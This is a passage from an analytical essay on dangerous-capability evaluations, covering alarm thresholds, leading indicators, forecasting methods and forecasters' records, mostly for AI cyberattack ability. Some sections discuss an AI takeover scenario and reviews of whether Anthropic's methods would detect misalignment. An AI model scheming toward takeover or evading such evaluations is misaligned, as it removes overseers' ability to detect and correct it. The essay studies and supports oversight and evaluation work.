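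These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it lengthened the interval for improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation from three months to six. If those improvements alone halved errors every four months, a model just below a 10% alarm threshold would reach 25% after three months and 44% after six. The sections of the 2026 version cover risk reports and a safety roadmap.

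Google's framework defines "alert thresholds" by their purpose, which is to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress gets too fast for the buffer. Unlike a fixed factor of six, this approach can adapt to a change of pace. But it gives outsiders less to check, since the company judges for itself whether the buffer is still large enough.

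### From percentages to months

Whether an alarm leaves enough time depends on how long a model takes to get from the alarm level to the danger line. Under the all-steps rule, the error rate must halve log₂(ln A/ln L) times in between, where A is the completion rate at the alarm level and L is the completion rate at the danger line. The table assumes errors halve every four months. It also gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success at the alarm level.

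| Completion rate at the alarm | Runs needed | Months until 50% | Months until 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 4.9 | already past |
| 10% | 29 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 59 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 299 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13.3 | 6.3 |

Lowering the alarm from a 10% completion rate to 1% takes ten times as many runs and gives exactly four more months of warning, wherever the danger line is. The error rate halves in four months, and each halving replaces the completion rate with its square root, which raises 1% to 10%. Another tenfold increase in runs, which lowers the alarm to 0.1%, adds only 2.3 months.

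The assumed pace is close to what evaluators have measured. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and that the doubling time for METR's software tasks was 4.2 months. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, doubling that length means halving the error rate. At 4.7 months per halving, an alarm at a 10% success rate gives about eight months' warning before the rate reaches 50%. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would have implied about 14 months' warning. A developer who set the margin then and didn't update it would have lost almost half of the expected warning time.

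The margin also shrinks if a task needs only 15 of its 20 components to succeed. At the same four-month pace, a model then goes from 10% to 50% in a little over two months, compared with about three and a half months for a task with a single uncertain step. An alarm at a fixed percentage is therefore least useful for tasks in which a model can recover from mistakes.

All these figures are based on continuous progress, but developers release models in steps. If a new model halves errors twice, it can go from just under 10% to 56% at once, and an alarm at 10% gives no warning. An alarm at 1% would still give warning before a release of that size, but not before one that halves errors three times. Steps can be even larger. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, the hardest network that AISI has built, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 runs out of 12, which puts the lower end of the exact confidence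 interval for its success rate at 74%. Getting from 1% to 74% under the all-steps rule takes almost four halvings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the assumed pace. An alarm based on completing Zero Energy would have been silent for Sol and then sounded far too late.

Testing unfinished versions of a model makes the steps smaller. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, which had 3 and 6 completions in 10 attempts. Taken at face value, these results put the two versions about five months of progress apart.

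### When safeguards take longer to build than the warning lasts

Safeguards range from those ready to switch on to those that need years of work, and the necessary alarm level falls extremely fast as the time needed increases. To give six months' warning before a 50% line, at four months per halving, the alarm must sound at a 14% completion rate. One year's warning requires an alarm at 0.4%, which takes about 770 runs to detect reliably. Two years' warning requires an alarm at about one in 18 billion billion, which no test could detect.

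This is a serious problem for the most demanding safeguards. When Anthropic outlined the security it might need for a later generation of models, it expected to require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". Under the all-steps rule, an alarm based on completing a whole task can't give that much notice. Developers have to begin such work using a forecast, or measurements that start changing much earlier.

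For safeguards that take less time, the parts of the margin can be added in months. Suppose a developer tests every three months, needs another three months to put safeguards in place, and allows five months for attackers who use larger token budgets. These total 11 months, so with a danger line at 50%, the alarm should sound at a completion rate of about 1%. Detecting a rate that low takes about 300 runs. With only ten runs, the testers would see no successes 90% of the time, and the alarm would probably sound late even though the developer had set it at the right level.

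### False alarms and late ones

A lower alarm catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. The balance depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and L the extra cost of leaving a dangerous model without them. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, or will be before the next test, acting now is worthwhile when

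q > F/(F + L)

If a late alarm is 19 times as bad as a false one, the developer should act at a probability of 5%. Nobody knows this ratio well for AI, but it could easily be much higher than 19 when the possible harm is catastrophic.

False alarms can also cause unnecessary delays. Under Anthropic's first policy, an alarm raised before the required safeguards were in place would have stopped training. If the alarm proved too cautious, Anthropic would have had to write new tests and revise the policy before it could resume. Google's framework is more lenient, since it lets the company respond to an alert by moving the threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This avoids such delays, but a company under commercial pressure may come to treat every alarm as a reason to move the threshold.

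An alarm can be correct even when the model is below the line. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, which should happen if the alert threshold includes a margin. Such an alarm is false only if the model turns out to have been much further below the line than the margin was meant to allow.

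Developers have often chosen to risk a false alarm. Anterola and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached the company's High level in biology without definitive evidence, and that Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as over its line for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy made it a general rule to treat a model as having crossed a line unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2026 "cannot rule out" decision on Astra.

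Under such a rule, doing only a few runs triggers the alarm earlier instead of delaying it, because ten failures in a row cannot rule out a 30% success rate. This gives the developer a reason to do more runs, and to improve elicitation if the rule also covers it.

The mistake also does less harm if the developer can undo it. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model already in use proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers, look for serious risks among existing ones, and quickly add any safeguards needed. A developer that has let anyone download a model can do none of this, while other people can go on improving the model's tools for years. The margin for such a release therefore has to cover all later elicitation, not just what happens before the next test.

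## Which measurements give early warning

An alarm based on how often an AI system completes a whole attack can't give years of notice, because the completion rate stays near zero until shortly before it matters. The completion rate is a *lagging indicator*, a measurement that moves only once the change is well under way. Developers who need more time have to track a *leading indicator*, which moves well before the change.

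The table follows a model through a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. It assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, that an unaided attempt ends at the first failed step, and that the error rate roughly halves every four months. In the last column, a person completes up to two of the steps the model fails.

| Months before 50% | Success per step | Average steps completed | Finishes alone | Finishes with help |
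|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 2.4 | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 84% | 5.3 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 8 | 92% | 10.4 | 6% | 50% |
| 4 | 96% | 16.9 | 25% | 85% |
| 0 | 98% | 22.8 | 50% | 97% |

A year before the model can finish half its attempts, it finishes one in 256. Testers who made ten attempts then and recorded only completions would have a 96% chance of seeing none. But the average number of steps completed would already have doubled over the previous four months. The success rate per step rises earliest, but small gains in it are easy to dismiss.

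Human help brings the rise in completions forward by about eight months in this example. It also lets testers see what a model can do later in the attack. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, so testers can't tell from its average whether it could have completed step 20. They can find out by completing the blocked step themselves and letting the model continue. But a hint can give away the difficult part of a step, so testers have to decide in advance how much help to give.

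A larger token budget has a similar effect, so a test with a large budget today can show roughly what a test with a small budget will show some months later.

### Sampling until something works

Testers can also run the whole task so many times that even a tiny success rate shows up. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, did this with short tasks such as writing a small program. Their method, PassUntil, has four steps:

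1. The model answers the same question again and again, and a program checks each answer.
2. Sampling stops after one or two correct answers, or after about 100,000 attempts. If r of K answers were correct, the estimated success rate is r/K.
3. The researchers repeat this for models of several sizes and plot ln(−ln P) against ln N, where P is the success rate and N is the number of parameters. If the loss on every token falls as the same power of N, the points lie on a straight line.
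4. They extend the line to a larger model.

Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They predicted 5.987% and the model got 5.990%. Their other forecasts were less accurate. With a second series of models they missed the HumanEval score by about 3%, and on a task that involves guessing films from emoji they missed by 19%. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.6 times as much computing power to train. The method doesn't yet work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small gains.

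Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows a straight line, but at a different rate, the whole task improves more slowly than a straight line predicts. The easy steps drive the early gains, and the hardest step limits the later ones. A straight-line forecast from small models would then predict that a danger line will be crossed too early, which is safer than predicting it too late.

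But on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples, progress sped up as models grew, and a straight-line forecast would have given warning too late. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may follow an any-route rule internally: it may contain several mechanisms for the same task, any one of which is enough, so one that improves faster eventually takes over. A curve based on this idea fits the results better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they call their check of the explanation "superficial".

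Long attacks make sampling expensive. At $85 an attempt, each success would cost testers about $22,000 if a model finished The Last Ones once in 256 attempts, and about $5.6 million if it finished once in 65,536. Starting runs at several points along the attack and multiplying the success rates of the stages would cost far less. However, models may do better after a fresh start, as Qwen3-8B did in the arithmetic experiments, which would make the estimate too high.

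### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to make predictions from models that still do no better than guessing. It relies on fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of a single task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a task earlier in their development, and the more examples they get, the earlier it happens. The method uses this shift:

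1. Take saved versions of a small model that can't yet do the task.
2. Fine-tune each version on several different amounts of data, D.
3. For each amount, find the "elbow" E, the level of training loss below which accuracy starts to rise. The assumed curve is accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, A is the slope and B is roughly the score from guessing.
4. Fit a curve to the way the elbow moves with the amount of data: E = k × (log D)^α + C.
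5. Extend that curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted elbow was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one, meeting their standard for success. They then left out the more advanced versions of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it could predict the elbow from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it. On the other two benchmarks, it needed models trained with about half.

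Even the best of these forecasts, with a fourfold lead, reached only about one test ahead, because Anthropic's first policy required new tests at roughly that interval. Snell and colleagues contrast this lead with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve.

They also tried the method on APPS, a harder set of programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of these problems. They predicted that models of this type would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to test this.

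The method predicts where improvement starts, but a danger line may lie well beyond that point. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the starting point. They also warn that the method may help less with agents that have to combine many skills, as a cyberattack requires. Where fine-tuning does work, attackers who can download and fine-tune the model already have the ability that the method predicts for a later one.

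A cheaper approach, which *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes, is to track simpler tasks whose scores correlate with the later ability.

### Worst cases from a small sample

Heavier use can take a model across a danger line even if the model doesn't change. If each of a million requests has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures of this kind from tests that contain none. The requests form an any-route rule, and much of the risk often comes from the few most effective ones, so the method concentrates on those:

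1. For each request in a small test, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Even when the model refuses, the probabilities it assigns to the words of a harmful answer show how close it came.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reason to expect a straight line.
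4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, which gives the likely score of the riskiest request among n.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of requests can forecast the risk from a much larger one, using 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their forecasts of the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to work.

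A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast to judge whether to expect trouble after a thousand requests or a million. A more serious limit is that the test requests must resemble the real ones. Attackers change their requests when they see what fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test that case. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, while public chatbots handle billions a day.

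*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk of each request, then uses extreme value theory to predict the highest risk. It gives the chance that at least one of n requests has a risk above a level τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the share of requests at or below that level. If one request in 10,000 is above τ, the chance is about 10% for 1,000 requests and 63% for 10,000.

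The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure without sampling any examples of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to make this estimate from the algorithm a model has learned. ARC still lacks several of the components the plan needs.

### Indicators that fail

The success rate on the easiest step of an attack approaches 100% long before the attack is feasible, so an alarm based on it would sound too early to be useful. A saturated benchmark would warn too late, because its score stops rising when small improvements matter most. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and one that gets it right 99.9% of the time might score 49 and 50 on a 50-question test, but the first would finish a 32-step chain 52% of the time and the second 97% of the time.

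An average over steps can hide a bottleneck. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first 31 but 1% of the time at the last. Its average success rate is 96%. If it succeeded at that rate on every step, it would have a 27% chance of finishing the task, but its actual chance is 0.7%. If the model then improves to 99% on the last step, its average rises by three points and its chance of finishing rises to 72%. Evaluators therefore need to know the success rate on the weakest step as well as the average.

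Developers often rely on a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that both may appear at once if they have a common cause. Better supporting software can be such a cause. In one test of finding and exploiting memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time with the original software, but 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts when the same model used new software. An improvement like that could take a model past the precursor and the danger line at the same time.

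### Why a tipping point may warn and a product may not

Lakes and grasslands can collapse after years of looking healthy. As they approach the tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down* and use it as a warning sign.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the fold, a standard model of tipping points, to AI. The system behaves like a ball in a landscape with height V(x) = x³ − αx, where x is the system's state and α is a slowly changing condition. While α is positive, the ball rests in a valley at x = √(α/3). The valley's curvature there, 2√(3α), determines how quickly the ball returns after a push. As α falls, the valley flattens, and it disappears at α = 0.

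If α falls to a sixteenth of its value, recovery takes four times as long. Under steady random disturbances, the variance of x quadruples and each measurement becomes more like the one before. For example, the correlation between one week's value and the next might rise from 0.37 to 0.78. Ecologists can look for both changes without knowing where the tipping point is.

Multiplying probabilities needn't produce either warning sign. A finished model has no resting state that a push could disturb. If its attempts are independent, the correlation between one attempt and the next is zero however close the model is to the danger line. The variance of the results, P(1 − P), does grow as the completion rate P rises from 1% to 50%, but it depends only on P and would grow the same way whether the danger line were at 10% or 90%.

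Feedback can produce slowing down, as the fission analogy in If Anyone Builds It shows. When each neutron produces 0.9 new ones on average, half of a small burst dies away in about 7 generations, but at 0.99 it takes about 69. If AI research becomes a feedback loop, a comparable sign might be that the benefits of individual improvements last longer and longer. But Perrier leaves open what α would measure in an AI system, so evaluators can't yet monitor it.

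### Whether gradual progress gives warning

In a story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, an AI combines abilities such as persuasion, virus design and AI research to take over the world. The philosopher Will MacAskill has objected that language models have improved gradually, so such abilities are unlikely to arrive with little warning. But in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he denied believing that things will be "totally fine" as long as the trends continue.

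Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual changes can produce abrupt results. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, yet only humans have gone to the moon. They also compare AI progress to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then a few hours to cover the dish.

The bacteria example partly supports MacAskill. Somebody with a microscope could have measured the doubling time on the first morning, just as testers who count steps can see progress a year before a model finishes an attack. But they couldn't have predicted when the dish would fill without also knowing its size. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger argument is that AI has the same problem, because nobody knows how far AI systems are from the thresholds that matter.

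People who expect sudden change often cite chess, because computers went from usually losing against grandmasters to usually winning while their ratings climbed steadily. Such a climb produces a quick reversal in long matches but a gradual one in single games. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Going from 10% to 90% in a single game takes about 760 points, or 15 years for a program that gains 50 points a year. In a match of 101 games without draws, which goes to whoever wins the majority, the program's chance of winning goes from 10% to 90% over about 88 points, in less than two years. Anyone who followed single games would therefore have seen the reversal coming for years.

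A missing ability is harder to anticipate. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that long-term memory might be one, and that AI systems could suddenly become far more capable once developers supply it. As with any bottleneck, the longer the ability is missing, the steeper the final rise, because the other abilities keep improving.

Gradual progress gives good warning when testers know the component abilities and the rule that combines them. They know a good deal about both for an attack on a company network, where AISI can count the steps. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for an AI takeover, and an unlisted ability could improve gradually without anyone measuring it. MacAskill's argument is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for AI takeover, the scenario that started the dispute.

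### Whether the tests would notice

A reassuring result is useful only if it would probably have been different had the danger been higher. Suppose a developer's methods produce a low risk estimate 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of high risk should lower that only to about 8.6% after seeing a low estimate.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, raised this problem in October. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based their agreement mainly on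 the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so relying on it requires leading indicators of those abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The October review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or removed parts of it, but did neither.

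METR has also questioned the warning signs for AI that automates AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. An alarm tied to full automation would go off only after that speedup. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

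## Forecasting the date of a crossing

Forecasters can estimate when an AI system will cross a danger line by extending the trend in a leading indicator to that line. A single date is misleading because the trend, the latest measurement and the position of the line are all uncertain. Forecasters need a distribution of dates, and its early part often matters more for safeguards than its middle.

### From a trend to a range of dates

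Time horizons are convenient for this because they have grown roughly exponentially and, unlike a success rate, have no maximum. If H is the current horizon, L is the horizon at the danger line and D is the doubling time, the crossing is this far away:

T = D × log₂(L/H)

Suppose the best models have a horizon of 2 hours on cyberattack tasks, and a developer puts the danger line at 32 hours, somewhat longer than a human expert would need for The Last Ones. The line is then four doublings away. At 4.7 months per doubling, models reach it in about 19 months. A simulation replaces each of these numbers with a range:

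1. Draw the current horizon from a bell curve centred on 2 hours, with a standard deviation of half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4).
2. Draw the danger line in the same way, centred on 32 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling. It then has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 16 and 64 hours.
3. Draw the doubling time, which is 4.7 months with probability 50%, 3 months with probability 25% and 8 months with probability 25%.
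4. Calculate T, and repeat many times.

The inputs are illustrative, though AISI has published estimates of 8 and 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The median crossing date is 18.5 months away, with a 10% chance of a crossing within 10 months and a 90% chance within 34 months.

A developer who waited until the median crossing date to start building safeguards would be far too late. If a late alarm is 19 times as bad as a false one, the developer should have safeguards ready before the chance of a crossing reaches 5%, which happens after 8.5 months. The developer should start now on any safeguard that takes longer than that to build.

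The next table shows how much each input contributes, by fixing the other two at their central values.

| Uncertain input | Months until crossing (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|
| Current horizon | 16 to 22 |
| Danger line | 13 to 25 |
| Doubling time | 12 to 32 |
| All three | 10 to 34 |

Errors in the horizon and the line both change the estimated number of doublings left. If the errors are unrelated, their standard deviations combine to √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.1 doublings, which is only slightly more than the larger one alone. A shared error can cancel, as it does when the human working times behind both numbers are too long by the same factor. An error in elicitation doesn't cancel, because it affects only the measured horizon.

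The error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left, so it matters most for distant lines. For a line one doubling away, the fast and slow trends differ by only five months. But with the same uncertainty about the horizon and the line's position, there is a 19% chance that models have already crossed the line. OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then a better estimate of the trend would have helped little, and more testing was the right response.

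### Several lines at once

Developers usually watch more than one danger line. Suppose there are three, each with a 20% chance of being crossed this year. If the crossings are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they are perfectly dependent, either all three happen or none does, and both chances are 20%.

Real cases probably fall in between, because general progress moves models towards every line. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a fast year, in which each line has a 50% chance of being crossed, and that in any other year each line has a 10% chance. The overall chance of crossing each line is still 20%.

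| Lines crossed this year | Independent | Fast or slow year | Perfectly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 49% | 42% | 20% |
| At least two | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| All three | 0.8% | 3.2% | 20% |

Each column adds up to 60%, because the expected number of crossings is 0.6 in every case. Dependence only changes how they bunch together.

Whether the lines are independent affects what a developer should prepare. If they are, the developer will probably face a crossing within two years, but usually only one at a time, so a single team could build the safeguards for each line in turn. If the lines are dependent, a year with no crossings is more likely, but several crossings may come together and require safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research all at once. A team that can handle only one crossing a year has a 10% chance of being overwhelmed if the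 lines are independent and a 20% chance if they are dependent.

Dependence also means that the first crossing is evidence that the others are more likely. In the middle column, learning that models have crossed one line raises the chance for each of the others from 20% to 35%, whereas it would stay at 20% if the lines were independent. The dependence is not perfect in practice, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology.

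Estimating the dependence between crossings directly means asking a conditional question, such as how likely a biological crossing is if a cyber crossing happens first. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### The cyber trend as a test

AISI's cyber horizons show how quickly such a forecast can go out of date. At the 80% success rate AISI uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

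In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. At that rate, a line four doublings away would be crossed in 32 months, in July 2028. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which moves the same crossing to June 2027, still counting from November 2025. Three months of new evidence had made the forecast date 13 months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

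The February estimate had looked fairly secure because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn. That would put the crossing of a line four doublings away about 16 to 20 months out, a fairly narrow range. The check showed that no single past model determined the result, but it couldn't test whether the next models would follow the same trend, which was the larger uncertainty.

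The choice of starting date can matter more than any single model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Four doublings take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. AISI's February fit starts with data from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. That is a sensible point to expect a change in the trend, but deciding that the older data no longer apply is still a judgment.

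The level of the trend is also uncertain. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) found a doubling time of about 5 months in June 2025, much closer to AISI's later estimate than to its November one, and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models at the time. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus Research put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at around three hours. Faster progress may explain some of this tenfold gap, but much of it could come from differences in testing, since Peters used a different set of tasks and gave models only one attempt at each. A forecaster who joined the two measurements into one trend would get a doubling time of under two months, which neither study supports.

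AISI's measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for this forecast. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI has few human timings for these six, and a larger sample might include long tasks that models find much easier or harder. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, so the result gives only a lower limit on its time horizon. If those tasks are representative, the horizon is at least about 12 hours, which leaves at most 1.4 doublings to a line at 32 hours. At 4.7 months per doubling, the crossing is at most about seven months away and may already have happened.

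Whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend matters more for distant lines. If models jump seven months ahead and progress then returns to its old pace, every later crossing comes seven months early. If the doubling time instead falls from 4.7 months to 3, a crossing one doubling away comes less than two months early, and one eight doublings away comes nearly 14 months early. A crossing four doublings away comes about seven months early in either case, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

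Epoch AI also estimates a 7-month lead for Mythos Preview on tests of exploiting known flaws. GPT-5.5 was only about 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5. The comparison depends on the version of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave selected partners in April was much stronger. The models also scored near the maximum on several of the first tests used to compare them, which hid part of the difference.

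The date would move much less clearly if the danger line concerned finding software flaws. Epoch AI counted serious flaws reported at 21 organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Spending may explain much of this jump, because Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. On curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious than in finding flaws. The same release could therefore bring one crossing forward by months but barely change the date of a closely related one.

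The trend did not slow after the spring. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI had given it stronger security than The Last Ones and had not deliberately planted a route through it. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

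None of this establishes when AI will cross an actual danger line. AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well these abilities will work against defended systems. Forecasting the date also requires knowing where the line is, which faster measurements of the trend won't reveal.

A second date to forecast is when a model that anyone can download crosses the same line. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. If a closed model crosses a line in month 19, an open-weight one might follow between months 23 and 26. Developers need their own safeguards in place by the first date, while everyone who has to defend a network has until roughly the second, because restrictions on access no longer help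 much after that.

### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

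Later forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

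*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

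Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. One forecast was that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two main reasons for the error. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Under the all-steps rule, low scores are even more misleading, because halving the per-step error rate takes a model from 2% to 14%.

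Forecasts one year ahead have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on three other tests. But it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, so forecasts of when AI will cross a cyber danger line may be less reliable.

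The record doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The tendency to underestimate progress is well established for test performance, but it may not apply to a risk threshold, which depends on harm in the world and so also on how quickly people adopt and misuse the models.

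### Whether averaging helps

Combining forecasts usually improves them, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

Mistakes that forecasters share don't cancel. If each forecaster's date has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error of

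s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors are independent, averaging 100 forecasts reduces the typical error to 1.2 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 8.5 months, and adding a million more forecasters would not noticeably improve on that. Checking how closely the forecasters agree would not reveal the shared error, because it moves all their dates together.

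A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers is an extreme case. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The median of so many estimates has little random error, so nearly all of the 28-year miss was error that the respondents shared.

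Averaging forecasts from several different methods should be more useful than averaging forecasts from many people who read the same news, because a trend extrapolation, a panel of experts and an estimate built up from the separate steps of an attack are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. AI forecasters make it easy to get hundreds of opinions, but models trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes, as the AI judges in Kohli's study did. The most accurate short-term forecasters should not get extra weight on catastrophic risk without further evidence, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on risks over this century.

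### When AI speeds up AI research

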